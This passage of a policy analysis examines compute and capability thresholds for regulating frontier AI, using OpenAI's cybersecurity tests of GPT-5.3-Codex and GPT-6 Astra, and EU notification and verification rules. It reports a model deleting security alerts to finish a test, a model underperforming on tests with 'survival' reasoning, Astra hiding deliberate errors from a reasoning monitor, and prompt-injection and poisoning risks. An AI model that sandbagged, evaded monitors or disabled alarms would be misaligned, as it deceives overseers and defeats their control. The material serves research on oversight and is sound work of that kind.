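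Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. That rating means only that the underlying technology exists, not that it would withstand someone trying to defeat it. He judged none of the 20 adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed exactly on five, so the individual ratings are only approximate. Cloud companies also can't monitor or control inference by anyone who runs an open model on their own computer.

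Capacity reports are therefore most useful for large companies and clusters that officials can find. They would add, at moderate cost, a rough measure of how much work a developer's models can do. There isn't yet enough evidence to say what level of capacity should trigger heavier duties.

### Training spread over many sites

In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Ball describes how decentralized training could make large runs harder to detect. Developers want to spread a single run over several data centres, partly because few places can supply enough electricity for the largest runs. Splitting a run doesn't change its legal total, since an operation counts wherever it takes place. But some proposals rely on data centre owners to notice large runs. SB 1047 would have required them to identify any customer who used enough compute to train a covered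 model. If a run is split among many owners, each may host too little of it to trigger that requirement.

Spreading a training run across sites is difficult because the sites have to keep exchanging updates to the model. For a model with 405 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one full set of updates is 810 gigabytes. Sending it over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over a minute, and training involves many such exchanges. Researchers are working on methods that exchange less data. Ball was unsure whether developers could ever combine data centres with different owners or different kinds of chips, and he didn't much expect the leading AI companies to hide their training this way.

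Part of his argument has held up in practice. Google said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several of its own data centres, so a single company can train one of the world's largest models this way. This did not hide the model, and Epoch could still estimate its compute. Training on computers with many different owners was still at a much smaller scale. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1, which it had trained on machines on three continents. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which works out to about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The EU threshold is more than 160 times higher.

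Transformer adds that a company is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it when there is a good chance of being caught. This argument is persuasive for companies that want to sell their models openly, but less so for a foreign government or a criminal group. The simplest remedy is to require the developer to report and to count its computing operations across all sites, as the EU and California do. Reports from data centres can then be used to check the developer's figure.

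### Wide use

A model that could not help anyone build a weapon may still cause great harm if hundreds of millions of people depend on it. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a system that handles billions of dollars of commerce a day. An attacker might hide instructions in a web page to make the system reveal private information, or plant material in its training data that makes it fail later. One weakness could then affect businesses in every industry at once. Goemans and colleagues add that many AI agents acting together, for example in financial markets, could set off a chain of failures that testing one model would not reveal.

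Training compute is a weak guide to these risks. Heim and Koessler expect more capable models to attract more users, so compute is related to the number of users, but price and marketing also affect that number. They suggest combining compute with the number of users so that a rule covers the most widely used models.

The AI Act already includes reach among the criteria for designation. Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission still has to decide whether to put the model in the systemic-risk class, but it has a figure to work with. The Digital Services Act goes further and makes the number of users a trigger in itself.

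Transformer objects that regulators can count users only after release, when it is too late to prevent some dangers, and that user numbers are a worse indicator of a model's performance than compute. Both points are right if the danger is a biological weapon, but they matter much less for risks that come from dependence, because those risks grow with the number of users. Duties to report incidents and monitor for attacks can reasonably start when a model becomes popular.

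Developers can easily count the users of their own services. Counting becomes unreliable when other companies build the model into their products, since one business customer may represent a single office or a million shoppers. Nobody has a complete count for open models, because people can copy them freely and a download may lead to no use or to a service with millions of users. A trigger based on user numbers would also cover some popular but weak models, so it should impose duties about reliability and security rather than the full set of tests for dangerous abilities.

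### Internal use and the developer as a whole

A model with no outside users can also be dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that uses a powerful model privately to trade on financial markets. They also describe a developer using a model with hidden aims to train new models or guard the company's computers, which could spread a fault in one system to others. Other dangers come from the company's conduct rather than from a model. For example, a company could fail to protect the design of a much better training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems.

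Two models can also be riskier together than either is alone. One might be very good at carrying out long tasks but know nothing about dangerous pathogens, while an older, weaker model has that knowledge. A rule that applies to each model separately could miss what they can do together.

Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore propose to regulate the company. In their sample wording, the rules would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They define advanced AI as broadly trained models intended to reason about as well as a typical human, or better. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

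Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking than like drugs. Many financial rules depend on a bank's size, because its products change quickly and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulation applies to each product, because a pill that has left the factory seldom becomes more dangerous through something the company does later.

Their approach also avoids some counting problems. A covered company could report at regular intervals on what its systems can do and which precautions it takes, so officials would not have to decide whether an update is a new model or how to count synthetic data. Because the trigger includes planned spending, it would cover a well-funded start-up with no sales, which a revenue test would exempt.

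But a spending trigger is also hard to define. Someone has to decide which salaries, chips and experiments count as advanced AI research, and a large technology company may use the same staff and computers for many purposes. A trigger based only on compute spending, an option the paper mentions, would be easier to audit. Either way, the threshold has to be high enough that few companies are near it, so that accounting disputes rarely change whether a company is covered.

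A company could also split its spending among subsidiaries. The authors reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that the attempt would be conspicuous in an industry with so few leading firms. This is convincing within one country, but an American regulator would find it much harder to audit a developer in China.

The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less. DeepSeek put the rental cost of the chips for V3's final training at about $5.6 million. That figure excludes its earlier research and experiments, but it shows how little it can cost to train a capable model once a developer knows how to build it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier. They would still regulate the leading companies separately and spend heavily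 on protecting infrastructure against misuse.

A law can also combine the two approaches by covering a whole company once one of its models is large enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this a sensible intermediate step. California's SB 53 comes close to this by requiring the large developers that must publish safety plans to also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This brings private use under the law without a new measure, but a company whose models all stay below 10^26 does not have to submit these summaries.

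The legal position is less settled in the EU. According to legal research Ansari cites, the AI Act applies to systems a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions, but he finds that nobody has worked out in detail what this means for running those systems.

### Choosing a remedy for each gap

Designation and company-wide duties are the best additions to start with, because European and Californian law already contain versions of both and neither requires new technology. Reach is a useful addition for widely used services. Inference capacity is worth reporting now, so that legislators have data before they attach heavier duties to it. None of these measures would do much about a capable open model that someone runs privately. For that case, governments have to rely on laws against misuse and on better defences.

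| What training compute misses | Remedy that fits | What it adds | Who could measure it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A capable general model below the threshold | Designation under criteria such as Annex XIII | Covers a model because of its abilities | Regulator and independent experts | Slow, and depends on noticing the model |
| A harmless model above the threshold | Rebuttal by the developer | Removes needless duties | Developer, with checks by the regulator | Evidence comes from an interested party |
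| A small specialised model | Rules on dangerous data or on particular uses | Covers harm that needs little compute | Developer and the regulator of that field | Needs specialists for each field |
| Gains from inference and tools | Tests with those improvements, and reports of inference capacity | Shows what a model can do in use and on what scale | Testers, developers and cloud companies | Tests go out of date, and capacity says little about purpose |
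| Training spread over many sites | A duty on the developer to count all sites | Gives one total for the whole run | Developer, with data-centre records as a check | Weak against a developer that hides its work |
| Dependence on a widely used model | A trigger based on reach | Covers popular models of modest ability | Developer, from its customer records | Available only after release, and unreliable for open models |
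| Internal use, or several models working together | A trigger based on the developer's spending | Covers the company's conduct as well as its models | Auditors | Misses dangerous developers that spend little |

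## Setting capability thresholds and testing models against them

Designation under the AI Act, like most remedies for the gaps in a compute threshold, depends on someone finding out what a model can do. A capability threshold turns that finding into a rule. Writing one takes seven steps:

1. Describe a route by which a model could lead to serious harm.
2. Name the ability that opens the route.
3. Choose tests that stand for the ability.
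4. Set a warning level below the dangerous one.
5. Decide how hard testers should try to bring out the model's full ability.
6. Attach safeguards to each level.
7. Say who decides when the results are unclear.

OpenAI has published enough about its cybersecurity thresholds to follow all seven steps with real models.

### From a route to harm to an ability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it can trace a plausible path from a model to such harm and can measure the abilities involved. The harm must also have been impossible with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or beyond remedy. Three fields met these criteria, and each has two levels.

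| Field | High | Critical | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a threat without human help | High |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks on such targets from a broad goal | Critical |
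| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research | Below High |

A rule that relies on tests will leave out some dangers because people can't measure them yet. OpenAI set no threshold for autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and gathers resources on its own, because it thought its account of the danger wasn't developed enough yet. It also left out nuclear weapons, which its staff can't fully study without classified information.

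For cyberattacks, OpenAI went through past incidents that had caused severe harm. As OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains, each had taken three skills: finding advanced ways to break in, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards.)

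Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* similarly identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow one. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies mostly ask whether a model could cause harm and neglect how likely it is to do so, which can make a threshold stricter than it needs to be. They suggest starting with a few important scenarios and using evidence from near misses and small-scale harm to judge the likelihood. Such evidence is scarce for attacks that nobody has yet carried out, so for now thresholds based on what a model could do are easier to defend.

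### Tests that stand for the ability

OpenAI can't test a model by having it attack a real power company. For GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, OpenAI used one substitute test for each of the three skills.

GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles where the model breaks into a program or machine to retrieve hidden text. CVE-Bench consists of real flaws in web applications, which the model had to find from outside without seeing the source code. OpenAI ran 34 of these challenges three times each, and GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 90 per cent of runs, against 87 per cent for its predecessor. The biggest improvement came on Cyber Range, a set of 15 multi-step attacks on simulated networks, where the new model completed 12 and the old one 8.

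GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI considers passing them necessary but not sufficient for the High level, because the tests are easier than real operations. The puzzles have pre-scripted solutions, web applications are a limited class of target, and no defenders watch the simulated networks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out.

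A model passes a Cyber Range scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so a pass is weak evidence of dependability. A model with a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt would pass 56 per cent of the time. CVE-Bench was OpenAI's measure of consistency, and the two models differed on it by about three runs out of 102. OpenAI had decided that GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough for High. If it based that decision mainly on CVE-Bench, the margin was small.

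### Setting a warning level

Safeguards take time to build, so a company needs to know when a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability. OpenAI therefore decides in advance which test scores would suggest that a model may have reached such a level, and calls these scores "indicative thresholds".

Human experts' test scores can be used to set a threshold. On a virology test from the nonprofit SecureBio, 36 experts averaged 22.1 per cent, and an expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8 per cent. OpenAI rounded the latter to 31 per cent and used it as its indicative threshold for High. GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, scored 56 per cent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Most of the work that would count as Critical in biology has no such human baseline. OpenAI used internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts to set several of the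 threshold scores for Critical, which it calls preliminary.

The gap between the warning level and the dangerous level should depend on how fast models improve. If an ability doubles every four months and the safeguards take eight months to build, the warning level has to be at most a quarter of the dangerous one.

Cybersecurity shows how little time a company may have before its models cross the next threshold. In its November 2025 *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, OpenAI placed that model below High but expected later ones to cross the threshold in the near future. Less than three months later it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, and about seven months after that it classified Astra as Critical. When the framework came out in 2025, the commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* had already questioned whether High was set too high and, with good reason as it turned out, how quickly models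 would go from High to Critical.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" below its critical capability levels to give an earlier warning. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, they trigger proportionate assessment and mitigation once a risk becomes significant.

### How hard to try

A low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough at elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. OpenAI wants its testers to match what a capable attacker could achieve, so they use the model's strongest settings, the best scaffolds available and, where necessary, a version that almost never refuses. If OpenAI planned to release the model's parameters, the testers would also fine-tune it, since attackers could do the same. The company still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because someone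 may find a better method later.

The way refusals are scored can decide whether a model appears to cross a threshold. On a 60-question test about practical problems in making biological weapons, Astra answered 63 per cent correctly, below the indicative threshold of 80 per cent. But it had declined many questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 per cent. The true figure is somewhere in between, and using the upper one is the safer choice, although a model that refused every question would then score 100 per cent whatever it knew.

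The length of a test can also change its result. OpenAI asked Astra to find unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and turn them into a working attack, with up to 64 helper agents. Human experts supervised but could not give it ideas. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, so a tester who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. A rule should therefore state how much time, computing and expert help testers must provide, preferably based on what the attackers of concern could obtain.

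### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), it believed that Astra met the threshold.

The automated tests of Astra were partly misleading. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into attacks. But in one case it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, and instead recalled and used a different one. OpenAI then built a version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.

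The supervised experiments were closer to the wording of the threshold. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. That browser turned out to lack some of the usual protections, but the model adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account in less than 12 hours.

The outside evidence was less clear. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive cyber abilities, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

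OpenAI's Critical threshold requires attacks on "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI publicly described success against one browser and one operating system, along with Irregular's findings. It read its own wording more cautiously than it had to, and a company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have argued that this evidence fell short.

### Safeguards and the final decision

Under the framework, a model rated High in cybersecurity needs protection against theft and misuse before release, and protection against its own unauthorised actions before large-scale use inside the company. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that in 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what these safeguards should be. OpenAI's policy was to halt further development until it had.

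OpenAI began to strengthen its safeguards in August, before it had decided Astra's capability level. It isolated the test environments, encrypted the model's parameters, monitored the model's reasoning and actions, and paused work that did not yet meet the new requirements. It released Astra in September after judging the safeguards sufficient, but at first gave only a small group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work. The 2025 framework gives outsiders no standard for checking whether the safeguards were sufficient.

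OpenAI staff compile the test results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments. The group can find that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research such as expert testing. It isn't bound by the scores, because it also considers how reliable the tests were. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

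The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The safeguards a company attaches to a threshold can therefore depend partly on those of its least careful competitor.

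### A threshold for AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is reached when AI doubles the pace of progress for a sustained period. In its September 2026 system card, the company did not find that it had reached this threshold.

A threshold based on the speed of progress avoids some of the problems with substitutes because it measures the feared effect directly. But someone has to decide how long "sustained" is and how much of the acceleration is due to AI. METR's later estimate for Anthropic shows the difficulty. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Applying the same calculation to METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 gives a range of 1.4 to 2.4, and the threshold of 2 lies well inside it.

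Forethought's research note *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) makes such a threshold precise by setting the danger line at a threefold acceleration in software progress and the warning at a twofold one. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability normally halves every year, three years of progress would cut it to an eighth. The warning would then be a reduction of that size within 18 months. The long period makes a lucky run of discoveries less likely to set off a false alarm. If AI is very probably the cause, a year's progress in six months is enough for a warning. Companies could investigate the cause through staff surveys and randomised trials in which only some researchers use the AI.

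Waiting 18 months for a warning is risky if progress accelerates suddenly, so Forethought adds a test of perhaps ten AI research tasks. If a model can't complete five of them on its own, the company can argue that the model won't greatly accelerate progress. The test would only have to rule out a large acceleration, which is easier than measuring one.

OpenAI combines the two approaches. Its Critical level for self-improvement applies if a model becomes a superhuman research scientist, or if AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI calls the second condition a lagging indicator. It uses tests for its High level. In one, Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, which was below the indicative threshold.

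Forethought's threefold threshold and OpenAI's fivefold threshold can't be compared directly, because the first refers to software efficiency and the second to the time between model generations. Two companies with the same acceleration might therefore report it differently, and a regulator that wanted comparable reports would have to prescribe one definition.

### Google DeepMind's levels and the EU's

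Google DeepMind and OpenAI build similar models but disagree about which dangers need a capability threshold. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's thresholds, called critical capability levels. One covers manipulation that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI also studies persuasion but has no threshold for it, because it thinks these risks don't fit its definition of severe harm.

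The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI research, and it includes a tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness". A model with those abilities might notice that it is being watched and hide what it is doing. When a model reaches a relevant critical level, the company reviews a safety case before release, which is a detailed argument, with evidence, that the risk has been reduced to a manageable level. For advanced AI research abilities, Flynn and colleagues extend the review to large-scale use within the company, which makes sense because a model may speed up AI research without being released to the public.

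Under the AI Act, the EU has to identify "high-impact capabilities", a standard that moves with the most advanced models, whereas the companies' thresholds describe fixed abilities. In October 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published six external studies to help with the Act, including the one on compute by Erben and colleagues. Another proposes a way to identify these high-impact capabilities.

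The two kinds of threshold can give different results for an older model that is still dangerous, or for a leading model that can do nothing dangerous. A general ranking of models can help the Commission decide which ones fall within the Act's strictest class, but the Commission will still need tests of particular dangers to decide which safeguards those models require. The collection includes a separate study of safety benchmarks for systemic risk.

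### How measurement fails

One problem is deciding what counts as success when a model cheats. METR estimates GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scores cheating. A rule that applied at 40 hours would cover the model under the two higher estimates but not under the lowest.

How evaluators should treat cheating depends on the danger they are testing for. In one Cyber Range scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many alarms that the system blocked it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, got into the alarm system and deleted the alerts. OpenAI had left the key there by mistake, and after the company fixed this, the model failed the scenario. A real attacker could exploit such a mistake, so a score that ignores unintended routes could understate the danger. But in a test of research ability, finding the answer in a badly hidden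 file doesn't show how well the model does research.

Tests also become too easy. By September 2026 OpenAI had retired the capture-the-flag puzzles and CVE-Bench, two of the three tests it had relied on for the High decision in February. A perfect score on an easy test can still show that a model has passed a lower level, but not how far the model exceeds that level. New tests may soon become too easy as well. SRE-Bench, which OpenAI introduced with Astra, tests whether models can work out how a program functions without its source code. Astra solved 99.2 per cent of the challenges when allowed four attempts at each.

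More troublingly, a model might recognise a test and hold back. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology. In some cases the model wrote in its reasoning about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its release.

OpenAI tested whether it would notice a model deliberately underperforming. It instructed Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and the model's accuracy fell from 85 to 69 per cent. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this among the most important safety findings about Astra. The experiment shows that Astra can hide its ability when told to, but not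 that it would choose to. However, OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did.

Finally, a model may do well on a test without giving people much practical help. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a laboratory trial with 153 novices that found no significant uplift from AI on its main measure. This is an important reason for caution in interpreting the virology scores, because a novice has to do the work at a laboratory bench. However, the trial left wide uncertainty about smaller effects. If 153 people are split into two roughly equal groups and half of those without AI succeed, the margin of error on the difference is about 16 percentage points, so the trial would probably not detect an increase in the success rate from 50 to 60 per cent.

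The trial also predates Astra. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution and accepts that further laboratory studies may change this. That is reasonable while the written tests and the trial support different conclusions, but it means the High label in biology indicates a possible danger that has not been demonstrated.

### Objections and replies

Every capability threshold faces the objection that test results arrive only once a dangerous model exists. Developers can respond by testing unfinished versions during training, as OpenAI's framework provides for when the company's forecasts suggest a severe risk. Astra's case partly supports this response, since OpenAI announced its concerns and tightened its controls almost four weeks before release. But OpenAI had already built the model by then, and an early test can't show what later training or better scaffolds will add.

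Another objection is that developers assess their own models. OpenAI designed many of the tests for Astra, chose the passing scores and made the final decision, while having a large commercial interest in releasing the model. Outside testing reduces this concern. SecureBio examined Astra's biological abilities, and the UK's AI Security Institute examined features that might help it evade monitoring. OpenAI published findings from both.

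Outside testing has limits too. The institute had little time and could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent. In its framework, OpenAI promises independent evaluation only where it thinks a model warrants it and testers are available. Outsiders may also see less danger than the company does. In its *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex, Irregular called the High label a conservative posture and reported that the model had completed none of the testers' long attack scenarios. Such disagreement is useful because it shows readers how much of a decision rests on judgement.

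The vague wording is harder to fix. Words like "meaningful", "many" and "reasonably hardened" let a company reach the answer it prefers. Replacing them with test scores would make the rule clearer but would tie it to tests that may be obsolete within a year. OpenAI's practice of treating a threshold as crossed when it "cannot rule out" the capability is a good compromise, since safeguards then apply in cases of doubt. It also gives the company a reason to develop better tests, because only a convincing negative result lets it avoid the expense of safeguards.

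OpenAI warns that Astra's extra checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. As models become too capable for the tests, companies will be able to rule out fewer dangerous capabilities. If they place every new model above the threshold by default, the threshold will no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

### Why compute usually comes first

These difficulties help explain why researchers such as Heim and Koessler most often recommend applying a compute threshold first and capability tests second.

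Tests like those for Astra are too demanding for a regulator to run on every new model. A compute threshold reduces the number of models to test and gives developers less discretion over which ones are tested. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, while a legal compute threshold applies whether or not the company expects testing to find anything.

An invented example shows what the two stages gain and lose. Suppose developers release 300 models in a year, 10 of them dangerous. A compute threshold picks out 30 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones. Capability tests then detect 90 per cent of the dangerous models they examine and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The proportion of dangerous models that the regulator finds is

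0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

or about 7 of the 10, with one false alarm. Testing all 300 would find 9, but it would take ten times as many tests and produce 14 or 15 false alarms.

Even perfect tests would find only 8 of the 10 dangerous models, so the regulator would still need a power like the Commission's to designate a smaller model.

If capability tests came before the compute threshold, the regulator would have to test every model to find out which ones needed testing. Using compute alone would save the work of testing, but the regulator would then have to impose the same safeguards on every large model. Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and neither level in AI research, and the regulator could not have learned of these differences from Astra's compute total.

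## Notifying the regulator and verifying the figures

A compute threshold gives early warning only if developers report their largest models accurately and on time. Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Act doesn't define when a developer "knows" its model will cross the threshold, and outsiders rarely see a company's training plans.

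### When a developer can know

Erben and colleagues divide the development of a large model into six stages, and the developer knows more about the final total with each stage. The last column of the table shows what their remarks on timing imply for a regulator.

| Stage | Usual time | What the developer knows | What officials could still influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Design concepts, approximate size of the model, the most compute it could have | Everything, but the plan may change completely |
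| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | The design, rough size, amount of data, a preliminary plan | The plan and its safeguards |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Tested design and settings, a better compute estimate | The plan, though the method may still change |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and reserved chips | The run itself, before the main expense |
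| Start of training | Day 0 | Actual speed and utilisation of the chips | Whether the run continues |
| End of training | 2 to 6 months later | The exact total | Only the model's release and use |

The further a planned model is above the threshold, the earlier the company can know that it will cross. Meta's 16,384 chips would have taken Llama 3.1 405B past 10^25 FLOP even on the lowest assumptions about time and utilisation, so Meta could have given notice at the planning stage. A company with 6,000 H100 chips might expect to train for 60 to 120 days at 20 to 60 per cent utilisation, which gives a total of anywhere from 6.2 × 10^24 to 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If experiments then show that the chips reach 40 per cent utilisation and the run needs 70 days, the estimate narrows to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company knows that it will cross the threshold.

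Erben and colleagues recommend that developers notify the regulator when they commit their resources. By then the estimate is reliable, but developers haven't yet used most of the compute. The study is inconsistent about how much warning this gives. In the table, the commitment comes between a few days and two weeks before training. In the summary, the researchers write that developers are usually certain one to three weeks before. Elsewhere they write that developers settle the allocation of compute three to four weeks before.

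The difference matters because companies have two weeks to notify the Commission. A company that commits its chips five days before training and uses the full two weeks would give notice nine days into the run. If it had known three weeks ahead, its notice would arrive a week before training started. The Act also requires notice "without delay", so the Commission has grounds to object to a company that waits until training is under way.

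### What the notice contains

The Commission expects developers to forecast whether a model will cross the threshold. It reasons in its guidelines that they can do this because large runs need "the upfront allocation of compute resources", as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports. Developers use a secure platform called EU SEND to submit the notice, which must include the estimated compute and how they estimated it.

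Erben and colleagues would ask for enough detail for officials to repeat the calculation: the number and type of chips for each phase, the expected utilisation, the numerical precision, the size of the dataset, and the shortest and longest planned durations. The developer would send a fuller report after training and another once the model was final. They also mention a proposal to have developers predict the model's test results before the full run. Badly wrong predictions would show that the developer didn't understand what it was building, and the regulator could impose further requirements.

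An early notice gives the regulator time to prepare, though officials can learn little from it about danger because there is no model to test yet. If they need four weeks to assemble experts and test equipment, notice just before a training run of two to six months is early enough for them to be ready when training ends.

Early notice also makes rebuttal harder, because before training a developer can only point to the model's design and to similar models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, and a successful rebuttal ends them only when the developer learns of the decision. A developer therefore can't postpone its duties by filing a weak rebuttal.

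### Training without a clear start

The six stages are based on one large training run with a beginning and an end. Some developers may instead keep training the same model indefinitely, adding a little compute at a time. Others may add a lot of compute to an existing model. Since these developers already have a working design, they skip the design stage and may spend much less time on experiments.

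Suppose a developer has used 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and adds 2 × 10^23 a week. The total will reach the 10^25 threshold after ten weeks, without a new training run. Since later training by the same developer counts toward the total, a routine update could take a model already on sale over the threshold.

For such cases, Erben and colleagues suggest requiring notice when a developer commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. The developer in the example would notify the Commission at once if the period were six months, but would wait almost six weeks if it were 30 days. A longer period gives more warning but produces more notices about plans that developers later abandon.

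### Checking a declared figure

Officials can start by comparing the hardware and parameter estimates, which can differ by a factor of about two even when the developer reports honestly. Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence that the developer had broken the rules.

Suppose a developer reports a model with 100 billion active parameters, trained on 13 trillion tokens. The parameter method gives

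6 × 10^11 × 1.3 × 10^13 = 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP

which is below the EU threshold. But the developer's records show that it reserved 12,000 H100s for 90 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, the hardware method gives

12,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds × 0.4 ≈ 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP

The second figure is 4.7 times the first. Poor utilisation can't explain the gap, because the chips would have had to run at about 8 per cent of their peak speed, far below the usual range of 20 to 60 per cent.

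The officials should then ask what else the chips were doing. At 40 per cent utilisation, the declared training would have taken about 5.5 million of the 25.9 million chip-hours. Failed runs and safety tests, which don't count towards the threshold, may explain the rest. But if reinforcement learning or generating private synthetic data took even 8 per cent of the remaining chip-hours at the same utilisation, the model would be over the threshold.

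The developer in this example would pass a test that looked only for tenfold gaps. It would be better to ask for job records whenever the gap exceeds a factor of two and the higher estimate is above the threshold, and still treat a tenfold gap as a sign of something seriously wrong.

A dishonest company could make the two methods agree by reporting only 5.5 million chip-hours. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a company's own figures won't reliably expose fraud. An outside record of electricity use might expose it. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so at full power the chips would use about 18 gigawatt-hours in 25.9 million chip-hours but only about 4 in 5.5 million. The Act already requires developers to document energy consumption, but a developer's estimate is much weaker evidence than the electricity supplier's meter readings.

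Cloud companies' billing records are another outside check. They give an upper limit on the size of a training run, since the customer may have used some of the time for other work. They are less useful when the developer owns the data centre or belongs to the same group as the cloud company, as Google's AI developers do. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, where the Commission would need other governments' cooperation to demand records. For now, Erben and colleagues suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud company for the records and submit them as proof.

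Test scores can also provide a rough check on declared compute. A model that performs unusually well for the amount declared deserves a closer look, although its developer may have found a better method, as DeepSeek did.

Employees may be the best source when every document contains the same false information. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches, and the Commission's AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and European law may offer little protection to an engineer whose employer and home are outside the EU.

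### Finding undeclared runs

If a company never declares a training run, officials have no figures to compare. They have to find out which companies have enough computing power for such a run, then whether any of them has released a model in the EU without notifying the regulator.

Identity checks by cloud companies would help with the first step. A 2023 proposal by Egan and Heim would also have the companies add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Reaching a threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation, so a warning at half the threshold would come at 3.5 million. A customer who rented a quarter of the total from each of four companies would stay below that level at all of them, so the warnings work only if someone combines the companies' records.

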